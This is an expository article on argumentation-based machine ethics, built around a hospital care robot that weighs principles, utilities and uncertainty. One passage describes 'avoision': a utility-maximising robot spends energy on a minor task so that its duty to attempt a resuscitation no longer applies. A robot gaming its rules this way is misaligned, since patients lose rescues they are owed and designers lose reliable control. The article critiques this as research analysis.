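# Argumentation graphs for machine ethics: from the permissions of single principles to a final choice

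## The robot's decision problem and the ideas the model uses

An argumentation graph for machine ethics is a network of small arguments that a robot uses to work out what it should do. The robot uses some arguments to determine what a moral principle permits if certain facts hold, others to combine those permissions into a reason for each possible action, and a final argument to select an action. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany designed the graph so that its structure could also be used to explain a decision afterwards. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) develops the idea through a single example, a medical-care robot in a hospital.

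The robot looks after up to three patients, each in a separate room. Hallways connect the rooms to each other and to a charging station, and the robot uses one unit of energy for every unit of distance it travels. Once it starts to charge, it cannot stop until the battery is full. Patients send it requests for anything from a glass of water to a resuscitation, but the robot isn't told which task a request is for. It has only a probability for each possible task. The designers withheld the urgency on purpose, because patients who could mark a request as urgent would be tempted to mark all of them that way. When a request arrives, the robot can either answer it or recharge.

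*Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith 2023), the doctoral dissertation that revised the model, gives each task a priority (low, medium or high), an energy requirement and a duration. Tidying up always has low priority but can take one to five units of energy and one to five units of time, which makes 25 combinations. Fetching water and fetching a human can have any of the three priorities. Giving medicine has low or medium priority. Resuscitation always has high priority and takes five units of energy. A request can therefore be for any of 34 different tasks, only three of which have high priority. Unless urgent tasks come up much more often than their share of the list, the robot will usually be right to guess that a request can wait, but occasionally someone will die because it guessed wrong.

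### Constraining a useful robot

Speith takes the aim of machine ethics from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two founders of the field: machines should behave in a morally acceptable way towards the people who use them, and perhaps towards other machines. Safety engineers have long had a similar aim. Banks design cash machines so that a thief cannot easily get at other people's card details. Fixed safeguards like these do not help the care robot much. A cash machine does one thing in one place, while the robot works under changing conditions and with large gaps in its information, and sometimes there are objections to every option it has.

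People disagree about how much morality to put into the machine. The philosopher James Moor pointed out that "machine ethics" can mean anything from a few restrictions on behaviour to a machine with full moral capacities, including deliberation and free will. Baum and colleagues place themselves near the modest end. They want what they call ethically constrained instrumental decision-making, in which the robot looks for the best means to do its assigned job and moral principles restrict how it may do so. Speith calls the goal moral alignment, which means making the machine's behaviour better from a human point of view, even if only slightly.

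Speith gives several reasons for this modesty. Philosophers have argued for more than 2,000 years about which moral theory is correct, and a hospital cannot wait for them to agree. Speith also thinks that no existing machine has the sentience, self-consciousness or free will that philosophers usually require of a moral agent. There is also some evidence that building a complete theory into a machine can backfire. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reviewed studies of attitudes to self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers whenever this saved more lives. People wanted others to drive such cars but did not want one themselves. A car programmed to bring about the best consequences cannot do so if nobody buys it. This counts against only one theory in one setting, but it is evidence about how people respond, whereas the other reasons are philosophical.

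Some critics hold that a machine below a certain moral standard should not go into service at all. Speith grants that they may be right but replies that such machines are going into service anyway. This is a good reason to attempt modest moral alignment now, but it does not show that modest alignment is good enough for a robot that decides about resuscitations. Speith concedes that moral alignment will sometimes fall short of desirable standards.

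In *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, a paper for a conference in Florida in January 2018, Baum, Hermanns and Speith argued that a robot must be able to explain itself before people can justifiably trust it, even if someone has verified that it behaves well. They proposed generating the explanations with formal argumentation. In the second paper, for a workshop in Thessaloniki on 21 April 2018, Baum and colleagues used the arguments to make the decision as well as to explain it. That paper is dated 2019 because the proceedings came out that year. Baum, Hermanns and Speith withdrew a later journal version after the journal asked them to revise and resubmit it. Speith continued work on the model in a 2018 master's thesis and then in the dissertation, which rewrites and simplifies the formal part.

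### Cases, knowledge and expected utility

The formal setting begins with a finite list of variables that describe the robot's world: the time of day, the robot's position, its battery level, the waiting requests, the task behind each of them, and so on. A complete assignment of values to these variables is a world state, written $\omega = \langle \omega_1, \dots, \omega_n \rangle$, and $\Omega$ is the set of all possible world states. The robot knows the values of the first $k$ variables. Call this knowledge $\theta$. The world states that fit it are

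$$\Omega_\theta = \{\omega \in \Omega \mid \omega_{1:k} = \theta\},$$

where $\omega_{1:k}$ stands for the first $k$ entries of $\omega$. Each member of $\Omega_\theta$ is a case, a complete way the world could be for all the robot knows. The care robot knows everything except the tasks, so with one request waiting, Speith's version of the example has 34 cases.

For each unknown variable the robot has a probability distribution, which may depend on what it knows. The probability of a case is the product of the probabilities of its unknown parts:

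$$P(\omega \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=k+1}^{n} P_i(\omega_i \mid \theta).$$

Suppose that requests have come from rooms 1 and 3, and the robot doesn't know whether each is for resuscitation or a glass of water. The probability that it is for resuscitation is 0.1 in room 1 and 0.2 in room 3. There are four cases: both patients need resuscitation (probability 0.02), only the patient in room 1 does (0.08), only the patient in room 3 does (0.18), or neither does (0.72).

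This multiplication is correct only if the unknowns are independent of each other given the known facts. They often will be. But if a power failure has stopped the ventilators on the whole floor and the robot has not registered it, the probability of two emergencies at once is far higher than 0.02, and the formula cannot account for this. Baum and colleagues also assume that the probabilities have a sound basis, such as past statistics. They leave aside cases where nobody has a basis for any number.

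The set of options is $\Phi$, which for the care robot contains only answering and charging. Options are mutually exclusive, and Speith adds that they must be as specific as possible. "Drive to B" and "drive aggressively to B" therefore cannot both be options, because whoever does the second also does the first.

The robot also has a job to do, and a utility function $U$ measures how well things are going with it by assigning a number to every world state. Options have uncertain results, so the setting needs one more ingredient: $\mathit{Outcome}(\omega', \phi, \omega)$, the probability that option $\phi$, performed in state $\omega'$, leads to state $\omega$. The expected utility of an option is then

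$$EU(\phi \mid \theta) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \Big( \sum_{\omega' \in \Omega_\theta} P(\omega' \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{Outcome}(\omega', \phi, \omega) \Big) \cdot U(\omega).$$

The inner sum runs over the cases the robot might be in now and gives the overall probability of ending up in $\omega$. The outer sum weights the value of each result by that probability. If only the robot's job matters, it picks the option with the highest total. This is the standard approach to a Markov decision problem.

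Baum and colleagues use an example to argue against simply putting morality into $U$ as a large reward for saving a life. The robot is in room 1, and the patient there needs resuscitation. The battery has enough charge for the resuscitation but not for the trip back to the charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitation later.

In an invented example, a rescue adds 10 to utility and an empty battery subtracts 5. If the robot answers, it saves one patient and is then stranded, for a utility of 10 − 5 = 5. If it charges first, this patient dies, but with probability 0.6 it can save two later patients, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 20 = 12. The robot therefore leaves to charge. Raising the value of a rescue doesn't change the choice. At 1,000 per rescue, the totals are 995 and 1,200.

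Baum and colleagues think that the robot ought to stay. They say only that some ethicists would agree, so they add that people who saw a robot leave a dying patient would stop trusting it. They also believe that such a situation can be constructed for any assignment of utilities, which seems too strong. A penalty for abandoning a patient, set higher than anything the later rescues could bring, would keep the robot in the room. A consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, could also count the loss of trust as a bad result. Baum and colleagues allow that adjusting the utilities might be enough for a machine that was a full moral agent with a consequentialist outlook. Their better argument is that the care robot is not such an agent. Society wants to set its rules by saying explicitly, in advance, what it must not do, and a very large number in a utility function is a poor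 way to write down a prohibition.

### A promise and a need

The model represents the prohibitions as principles. Each principle has a condition and, whenever that condition holds, narrows the options to a permitted set. A problem arises when two principles apply at once and permit different options.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at the station at noon, and on the way you pass a man slumped on a bench who looks ill. One principle requires you to keep your promises, and it permits only walking on. Another requires you to help people in urgent need, and it permits only stopping. Each gives you a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an option but can be overridden by something weightier. If the man is having a heart attack, the overall verdict is that you should stop. Your promise still counts, which is why you owe your friend a phone call. If your friend had rung to cancel,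 that would be an undercutter, because it would remove your reason to go to the station without giving you a reason to stay away.

The philosopher W. D. Ross made this idea famous in 1930 as prima facie duties. Speith describes it as a standard reply to the objection that a morality of duties breaks down when duties conflict. On this view, duties may conflict as long as the conflict does not carry over into the overall verdict.

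In simple cases, ranking the principles is enough to reach a verdict. In Speith's example, someone must either lie or commit murder, and it is clear which principle should give way. Baum and colleagues rank principles this way for a robot that knows all the facts, and they call the procedure a deontic filter. But their principles are objective, meaning that whether one applies depends on how the world is, not on what the agent believes. If the man on the bench is only asleep, the principle about urgent need does not apply to him. You cannot tell from where you are standing whether he is, so a ranking alone does not tell you what to do. You also have to consider how likely he is to be ill and how much it would matter. The robot faces the same uncertainty with every request. Baum and colleagues therefore let the strength of a reason depend on the importance of the principle and the probability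 that it applies.

They trace the idea of deciding by weighing reasons to a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772. They add that an argument can encode a reason, so a theory of how arguments interact might serve as a theory of how to decide. Arguments also suit the purpose because everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can force you to take back a conclusion you were entitled to before. For example, if the man opens his eyes and asks you to let him sleep, you drop your earlier conclusion and walk on to the station.

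### Arguments that attack

Formal argumentation in its present form goes back to Dung (1995). *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* ignores the content of arguments. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair $AF = (AR, \mathit{attacks})$, where $AR$ is a set of arguments and $\mathit{attacks}$ is the relation that records which arguments count against which others. The framework can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. It is used to determine which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

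In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war disagree about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second speaker's government because it does not recognise the first speaker's government (argument $i_1$). The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual, so the first speaker's side is to blame ($a$). The first then objects that the second speaker's government is a terrorist government ($i_2$), which would justify the refusal to recognise it. The arguments $i_1$ and $a$ attack each other, and $i_2$ attacks $a$.

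A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. Of the eight possible sets here, five are conflict-free: the empty set, $\{i_1\}$, $\{a\}$, $\{i_2\}$ and $\{i_1, i_2\}$. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks each of the argument's attackers, and a conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. Both $i_1$ and $i_2$ attack $a$, but $a$ attacks only $i_1$ in return, so $\{a\}$ is not admissible. The other four conflict-free sets are. Dung calls an admissible set a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it. The only preferred extension here is $\{i_1, i_2\}$, which is also a stable extension because it attacks every argument outside it.

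A more cautious method gives the same result. It starts with the empty set and adds every argument that has no attackers, which gives $\{i_2\}$. Next, it adds every argument that this set defends. The set attacks $a$, the only attacker of $i_1$, so $i_1$ is added. Another round adds nothing, and the process stops at $\{i_1, i_2\}$, the grounded extension. The first speaker therefore wins by every method, assuming the charge of terrorism is true, which the framework does not check.

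The result is different without $i_2$, because two arguments that attack each other produce two preferred extensions, one for each, and an empty grounded extension. The promise and the need conflict in this way. If "go to the station" and "stay with the man" simply attack each other, both positions are defensible under Dung's theory, and the choice remains open. The robot has to choose, so something must mark one argument as stronger. In their retrospective on Dung's paper, Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020) list preferences between arguments, weights and probabilities among the later additions to the theory.

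They also distinguish two kinds of attack. A rebutting attack comes from an argument with a conflicting conclusion, as when two doctors recommend different drugs. An undercutting attack challenges the link between reason and conclusion, such as by questioning the clinical trial behind one doctor's recommendation. Dung's framework represents both with the same arrow, but the difference matters for moral reasoning. The friend who cancels and the man who needs help both stop you from going to the station, but only the man gives you something else to do.

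### Support and strength

Arguments can support each other as well as attack each other. *A survey of different approaches to support in argumentation systems* (Cohen, Gottifredi and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a newspaper's editorial board. One editor wants to publish a piece of information about a politician. Another says that it is private. A third adds that it concerns the politician's son, and a fourth says that the politician is the new prime minister, about whom everything is public. The remark about the son helps the case for privacy. In a graph that has only attacks, it could help only by attacking an argument on the other side, but it conflicts with neither of them. A bipolar argumentation framework therefore has two kinds of arrow, one for attack and one for support. *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2004) surveys such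 positive and negative relations.

Researchers disagree about what support means. On the deductive reading that Cohen and colleagues describe, anyone who accepts the supporting argument must also accept the supported one. On the necessary reading, nobody can accept the supported argument without accepting its supporter. On the evidential reading, an ordinary argument stands only if a chain of support connects it to evidence. None of these suits pro tanto reasons very well. If the promise deductively supported going to the station and the need deductively supported staying, anyone who accepted both reasons would have to accept two options that exclude each other. The general notion fits because it treats support as just a positive influence, with no further obligation.

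A positive influence of unstated size still does not settle anything, so the last addition is numbers. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, define a framework with four parts: a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function $\tau$ that gives every argument an initial strength. A rule called a gradual semantics turns the initial strengths into final ones, written $\sigma$. The simplest such rule is addition and subtraction:

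$$\sigma(x) = \tau(x) + \sum_{y \text{ supports } x} \sigma(y) - \sum_{z \text{ attacks } x} \sigma(z).$$

In their example, $b$ stands for buying a commodity and $c$ for selling it, with initial strengths 1 and 5. A market condition $a$ with strength 1 supports buying and attacks selling. The final strengths are 1 + 1 = 2 for buying and 5 − 1 = 4 for selling, so selling wins. If another argument $e$ of strength 3 also attacks selling, the final strength of selling drops to 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, and buying wins with 2. If instead the strength of $a$ rises from 1 to 2, the options tie at 3.

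Kampik and colleagues call this rule simplistic and use it for illustration. Most work keeps strengths between 0 and 1, and plain addition soon produces values outside that range. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) lists several alternatives, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Most of them use one function to combine the strengths of the attackers and supporters and another to adjust the initial strength based on the result. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) proposes a further alternative. The choice matters because two rules can rank the same options differently, and the graph itself does not determine which rule is right for weighing moral reasons.

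If arguments influence each other in a loop, the calculation has to repeat until their strengths settle. Sometimes they never settle, and the final strengths are then undefined. A graph without loops needs only one pass. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strengths equal their initial ones, and works forward through the graph.

The graph that Baum and colleagues propose is of this easier kind, because its arrows run only from earlier steps of the reasoning to later ones. The frameworks above attach numbers to the arguments. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2016) mentions that an attack or a support could have a weight of its own but does not include this in its approach. The moral graph attaches the numbers to the arrows, and each number is the strength of the support that an argument about one case and one principle gives to an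 option.

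## Which options are permitted when every fact is known

The model needs principles only if utilities cannot replace them. Baum and colleagues argue that they cannot, because a robot that maximises expected utility may leave a dying patient in order to recharge itself.

A consequentialist can reply by assigning a negative value to leaving and to the resulting loss of trust. Speith describes a more general version of this move, which philosophers call consequentialising. Any moral theory becomes a ranking of results if obedience to its rules is counted as one of the results that matter. Speith uses this to argue that moral theories differ less than people assume, but it also supports the consequentialist's reply.

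Skalse and Abate (2024) prove, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that the translation works for rules of the kind the robot needs. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. If a rule allows at least one action in every state, the reward can be 0 for each allowed action and −1 for each forbidden one. A robot that always obeys collects 0 in total and a robot that disobeys collects less, so the best-scoring behaviour is exactly what the rule allows. This reward ignores the robot's job, but points for the job can be added. If they can never make a difference of more than 1,200, a penalty of 1,201 for each breach ensures that obeying scores higher. However, the penalty has to attach to the act of leaving, and the utility function $U$ scores only world states, so the world state would have to include a record of what the robot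 has done.

The proof covers only the best possible behaviour, which real systems seldom find. Skalse and Abate therefore also ask whether a single reward can rank imperfect behaviours correctly. They show that it almost never can when one aim has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. Suppose robot A abandons a patient once in 1,000 shifts and earns 100 points per shift from its job, while robot B abandons a patient once in 2,000 shifts and earns 10. If not abandoning patients comes first, B is better. But with a penalty of 1,201 points for each abandonment, A scores about 99 per shift and B about 9. A larger penalty would rank B above A, but it would still misrank some other pair with closer abandonment rates.

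Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some sets of acceptable behaviours have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the present situation. To take an invented example, a hospital might accept a robot that keeps left in every corridor, or one that always keeps right, but not one that switches. If both habits earn the maximum reward, so does switching between them. This does not strengthen the case for principles, because a principle that depends only on the present case can permit left and right in each corridor but cannot require the same choice in all of them.

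The remaining argument is mostly practical. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, object that moral rewards assume moral quality can be quantified, require designers to decide how morality trades off against the robot's task, and leave the robot with no justification beyond a high score. The first two objections also apply to the argumentation graph, since it attaches numbers to moral reasons. The third seems stronger, because a robot can cite a written prohibition as its reason.

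### Principles and their ranks

A principle $\psi$ is a function that takes a case $\omega$ and returns $\mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega)$, the set of options that $\psi$ permits in that case. The principle applies in $\omega$ if it rules out at least one option, that is, if $\mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega) \neq \Phi$. Speith gives each principle one condition and one restricted set of options. The principle returns the restricted set when the condition holds and all of $\Phi$ otherwise. Designers therefore have to split a rule with several verdicts into several principles, which makes the list longer, but simple principles are easier to rank.

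The ranking sorts the principles into classes $\Psi_1 \succ \dots \succ \Psi_t$. Principles in the same class are equally important, and each outranks every principle in a lower class. Speith's template is the three laws of robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov later placed a law about harm to humanity above all three. With that law added, a robot could apparently kill someone who threatened humanity, even though the wording of the law against harming people had not changed.

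The deontic filter looks for the highest class with a principle that applies. It takes all the principles in that class that apply, written $\Psi^{\omega}_{\max}$, and keeps the options that every one of them permits:

$$\mathit{Perm}(\omega) = \bigcap_{\psi \in \Psi^{\omega}_{\max}} \mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega).$$

These are the options that are permissible overall. If no principle applies, every option is.

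For the care robot, Speith suggests two principles. If the task has high priority and the battery has enough energy for it, the higher principle permits only answering. If the task has low priority and the battery could not cover both the task and the trip back to the charger, the lower principle permits only charging. Suppose the robot is in the patient's room, two units from the charger, with 6 units of energy. Resuscitation takes 5 units, so the robot must answer, even though it will not get back to the charger. If the request is for tidying up that also takes 5 units, it must charge. If the patient wants a glass of water, which takes 1 unit, neither principle applies and both options are permissible overall.

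Suppose the patient needs resuscitation and the robot has only 4 units left. The higher principle does not apply because the robot cannot complete the task, and the lower one does not apply because it covers only low-priority tasks. Both options are therefore permissible overall, so the robot may either begin a rescue it cannot finish or leave to charge. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Speith imagines a robot in this position turning round to call a doctor. The robot surely should do that, but to reach that result, the example would need a third option and a principle requiring the robot to take it.

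When every fact is known, the ranking of the two principles makes no difference. A single request cannot have both high and low priority, so the principles never apply in the same case. Their ranking matters only when the robot doesn't know which case it is in.

### Dilemmas and liveness

Suppose that patients in rooms 1 and 3 both need resuscitation and the robot can go to either room. One principle permits only going to room 1, and another of the same rank permits only going to room 3. The intersection of these permissions is empty, so no option is permissible overall and the robot stops working. Philosophers call this a genuine moral dilemma and disagree about whether any exist. Most consequentialist theories rule them out, because some option always has the best results or ties for the best.

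Speith rules this out with an axiom called liveness. For every class $\Psi_m$ and every case $\omega$,

$$\bigcap_{\psi \in \Psi_m} \mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega) \neq \emptyset.$$

The axiom is a little stricter than necessary for the filter, since it also forbids conflicts in a lower class that the filter would never reach. More importantly, it bans sets of principles that contain a dilemma without resolving the dilemma. Designers still have to find a set without one, which is a hard computational problem when there are many principles. For the two patients, they could rank room 1 above room 3, but that would be arbitrary. It would be better to replace both principles with one that requires the robot to go to somebody whose life is in danger. This is easy because the two demands are of the same kind. When saving a life conflicts with respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, the principles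 can't be merged this way, and somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive definition in a footnote, under which an option is permissible overall if at least one of the top-ranked principles that apply permits it. Both rooms then qualify, and the robot keeps working. But this definition is also laxer when the principles don't conflict. If one principle permits rooms 1 and 2 and another permits rooms 2 and 3, the robot may go to any of the three rooms, even though room 2 would satisfy both principles.

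In the 2024 paper, Baum and colleagues instead use a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty. Their example is a simulated delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning, and someone else is standing on the bridge, where the robot would push them into the water on its way to help. One rule requires the robot to wait while a person is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If neither rule outranks the other, the robot works out which sets of obligations it could consistently meet, which here means either waiting or rescuing, and picks one at random.

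Suppose the robot picks waiting. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, then tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. The robot ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule and will follow that ranking the next time. So it doesn't halt, but it learns the missing ranking by getting the case wrong. Such a mistake is harmless in a simulation but could kill someone in a hospital.

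### Filtering, maximising and picking

A robot that knows all the facts can now decide in three steps. It applies the deontic filter, finds the options with the highest expected utility among those that remain, and picks one of these at random:

$$\mathit{dec}(\Phi, \omega) = \mathit{pick}\big(\mathit{dec}_{\mathit{inst}}(\mathit{dec}_{\mathit{filter}}(\Phi, \omega), \omega)\big).$$

In the invented example of the dying patient, charging had an expected utility of 12 and answering only 5. The filter removes charging before utilities are compared, so the robot answers. If the patient wanted water and the battery had plenty of energy, both options would pass the filter and the robot would choose the one with the higher expected utility. It picks at random only when options tie exactly. Liveness guarantees that at least one option passes the filter, and a finite set of options always has a best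 member, so the robot can always choose an option.

Speith notes that the robot needs to know only enough facts to determine which of the top-ranked principles apply. If a nurse has confirmed that the request is for resuscitation, for example, the robot doesn't have to know the time of day.

Later designs keep the same order. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a system whose moral module derives the permissible types of action and whose separate decision module chooses the action that best serves the system's goal. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds a hierarchy of moral reasons into a system that learns from rewards. Baum, Hermanns and Speith abandon the strict order when facts are uncertain, because a negligible difference in moral strength could then exclude a far more useful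 option.

Even with full knowledge, the procedure has a weakness, because it applies the filter to one decision at a time. Suppose the robot has exactly 5 units of energy and expects a call for resuscitation. Fetching somebody a glass of water first would leave it with 4. The principle that requires it to answer would then no longer apply, and it could charge, with an expected utility of 12 instead of 5. If its utilities reflect what it will be able to do later, it has an incentive to fetch the water. Speith discusses such permissible evasion of a duty, called "avoision", and replies that machines have no interest in it. That reply seems too hasty for a machine that maximises utility and can influence whether its rules apply. Designers could add a principle about keeping energy in reserve, but they would have to foresee the problem.

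### Using the lower ranks

The ordinary filter uses only the highest class of principles that applies, even where a lower-ranked principle could decide between the remaining options. Speith therefore describes a hard deontic filter for use when the robot has all the facts. It starts with the options that pass the ordinary filter and moves down the ranking class by class, keeping only those that each class also permits. It stops when the next class would rule out every remaining option.

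In an invented case, a patient who has refused resuscitation collapses. The robot has four options: resuscitate the patient, give medicine, fetch a nurse or charge its battery. All four principles apply.

| Rank | Principle | Options it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a patient whose life is in danger | resuscitate, give medicine, fetch a nurse |
| 1 | Respect a refusal of resuscitation | give medicine, fetch a nurse, charge |
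| 2 | Give no medicine without a doctor's order | resuscitate, fetch a nurse, charge |
| 3 | Recharge when the battery is nearly empty | charge |

The ordinary filter leaves two options, giving medicine and fetching a nurse. If giving medicine is more useful for the robot's job, the robot does so without a doctor's order, although it could have helped the patient without breaking the rule requiring one. The hard filter also applies rank 2, which leaves only fetching a nurse. Rank 3 would remove that option too, so the filter stops and the robot fetches a nurse.

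The hard filter is also closer to Asimov's laws, which require a robot to obey orders unless obedience would conflict with the law against harm. The robot should therefore follow an order to fetch a nurse when the law against harm permits both fetching a nurse and giving medicine. Under the ordinary filter, the order would have no effect, because a higher law already applies.

The dissertation's pseudocode for the hard filter mistakenly takes the union of the options kept so far and those that the next class permits, while the description requires their intersection. A union never removes options, so in the example the first step down would add resuscitation and charging to the two options already there, and the robot could resuscitate a patient who had refused it.

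Speith also writes that the hard filter guarantees an option permitted by the highest number of applicable principles in the highest classes. Even with the intersection restored, this is not quite right, because the filter accepts or rejects a class as a whole. Suppose two options are left and the next class has three principles. Two of the principles permit the first option, and none permits the second. Since neither option is permitted by all three, the filter stops and treats the options as equal.

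### Three ways of writing a principle

So far, each principle has come with an explicit list of what it permits. Speith finds this natural because people often think in the form "if this were the case, I would not be allowed to do that". It is also easy to program, since the robot only has to store each condition with its permitted set and check which conditions hold. But somebody has to write each list, and a complex system could need thousands of principles.

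A principle can instead rank the options from best to worst. In the workshop paper, Baum and colleagues wrote principles this way but used only the top place in each ranking. Speith's dissertation also uses the lower places when several equally ranked principles apply. One option then counts as at least as good as another overall only if every one of those principles ranks it at least as high. The permissible options overall are those that no other option is better than.

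Speith considers this because of liveness. Designers could place a default option near the bottom of every ranking, so that the robot would use it only in an emergency. With explicit lists, the default would have to be in every permitted set, so it would always be permissible. The rankings may not need a default, because a finite set of options always contains at least one that no other option beats.

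Speith objects to rankings by giving an example with two principles. Resuscitating the patient ranks first under one, and helping the doctors ranks first under the other. Comforting the relatives ranks second under both, yet according to Speith it would be the only permissible option.

Under the definition, all three options are permissible overall. The two principles rank them in opposite orders, so no option beats another overall. For example, one principle ranks resuscitation above comforting, and the other ranks it below. Comforting is the only permissible option only if each principle relaxes its demand and permits its top two options, since comforting is the only option in both sets.

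Speith's worry remains in a weaker form, because the robot may still comfort the relatives if that has the highest expected utility. Settling on a second choice that everyone can live with is a poor way to decide whether to save a life, though it is sensible when friends are picking a restaurant. A ranking cannot distinguish these situations, because it gives the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. Laws and social norms would also be hard to translate into rankings, because they seldom take that form.

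The remaining possibility is to write principles as formulas of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It has an operator $\mathbf{PE}$ for "it is permissible that" and an operator $\mathbf{OB}$ for "it is obligatory that". Something is obligatory if its omission is not permissible, so $\mathbf{OB}$ is short for $\neg\mathbf{PE}\neg$. The robot's higher principle becomes

$$\text{high priority} \wedge \text{cost} \leq \text{energy} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{OB}\,\mathit{perf}(\text{answer}),$$

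where $\mathit{perf}$ stands for performing an option. To find out what a principle permits in a case where it applies, the robot takes each option in turn and adds the statement that performing it is permissible. If this does not contradict the principle's formula, the principle permits the option. An obligation to answer excludes charging, because the robot cannot do both.

This notation is close to the way people write laws. It also makes it easy to state that "ought" implies "can". Speith adds this as an axiom, so no principle may oblige the robot to take an option it does not have. For example, a robot without the energy to resuscitate someone is not obliged to do so. Since options exclude one another, at most one can be obligatory at a time.

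But the translation from explicit lists needs more care than Speith gives it. The dissertation proposes to state that each option on the list is permissible, but such statements don't exclude any other option. "Answering is permissible" is consistent with "charging is permissible", so charging passes the test even if it was not on the list. The formula must also prohibit every option that is not on the list.

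Formulas with "or" cause deeper trouble. In the best-known problem, due to Alf Ross (not the W. D. Ross of prima facie duties), standard deontic logic implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. The robot's test fails in a different way on the formula "giving medicine is forbidden or fetching a nurse is forbidden". The permissibility of giving medicine is consistent with this formula, because fetching a nurse could be the forbidden option. The permissibility of fetching a nurse is consistent with it for the same reason. Both options therefore pass, although the formula means that at least one of them is forbidden. Speith concludes that such formulas cannot go into the model as it stands and sketches an alternative version based on a logic of action. Explicit lists avoid the problem, and the argumentation graph needs only the set of options each principle permits.

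## Building the three-layer graph when facts are uncertain

The robot has to give the deontic filter a complete case before the filter can return anything, but the care robot never has one. The 2024 design by Baum and colleagues runs its filter on labels for the morally relevant facts of the current situation. For the hospital robot, the missing fact is the urgency of the request.

In an invented example, a robot is at a patient's door with 5 units of energy and needs all 5 to reach the charging station. The patient has sent a request, which is for resuscitation with probability 0.1 and for a low-priority glass of water with probability 0.9. Answering would strand the robot in either case, because resuscitation would drain the battery and fetching water would use 1 unit, leaving only 4.

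Speith suggests two principles for the robot, and both matter here. The higher rescue principle requires it to answer if the patient needs resuscitation, while the lower battery principle requires it to charge if the patient wants water.

It could assume that the most probable case is the real one. The filter would then return charging, even if the chance of a resuscitation were 0.49. The philosopher Frank Jackson showed the problem with this approach in a 1991 example. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a complete cure a value of 100, relief 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has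 an expected value of 0, while A has 90. Jill should give A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

Not everyone accepts this. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) distinguishes objectivists, who say the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, from prospectivists, who say it is the one that makes most sense given what the agent can know. Mason defends prospectivism but reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman considered a case like Jill's and still held that the best drug is the right one.

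The robot's designers don't have to settle this dispute. Speith keeps the principles objective because laws and social norms don't depend on what a particular machine knows, and because it seems natural to define perfect behaviour first and then approximate it. But the decision itself has to be prospective. If the robot leaves and the patient turns out to have needed resuscitation, the robot has broken the rescue principle. Speith compares such failures to mistakes we excuse in people who could not have known better.

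### Why the permitted sets seldom overlap

A very cautious robot would take only options that are permissible overall in every possible case. It would compute

$$\bigcap_{\omega \in \Omega_\theta} \mathit{Perm}(\omega).$$

At the patient's door, this is the intersection of {answer} and {charge}, which is empty, so the robot stops. The liveness axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each case separately.

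Speith remarks that the intersection will often be empty, and this can happen with the robot's own task list. Suppose that a request comes from a room two units from the charger and could be for any of the 34 tasks. If the robot has between 1 and 6 units of energy, the intersection is empty, because the request could be for an urgent glass of water, which the robot would have to answer, or for tidying up that takes 5 units, in which case it would have to charge. With 7 units or more, the battery principle no longer applies to any task, and the intersection is {answer}. The robot would then have to answer every request that had any chance of being urgent.

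*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) describes the general difficulty for rule-based moral theories. If any risk of breaking a rule makes an act wrong, nothing is permissible, because every act carries some risk, but if an act is wrong only when it is certain to break a rule, everything is permissible. The robot would have the second problem if it could take any option that was permissible overall in at least one case. At the patient's door, both answering and charging would then be allowed.

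An obvious compromise is to set a threshold. Speith describes "subjective" principles, which apply when their condition is probable enough. If $c_\psi$ is the condition of principle $\psi$, the principle applies when

$$P(c_\psi \mid \theta) = \sum_{\omega \models c_\psi} P(\omega \mid \theta) \geq \varepsilon,$$

where the sum runs over the cases in which the condition holds. With a threshold of 0.05 for both principles, both apply at the patient's door, and the robot answers because the rescue principle has the higher rank. With a threshold of 0.2, only the battery principle applies, and the robot charges. A 19% chance that the patient is dying then counts for nothing, while a 20% chance decides the matter.

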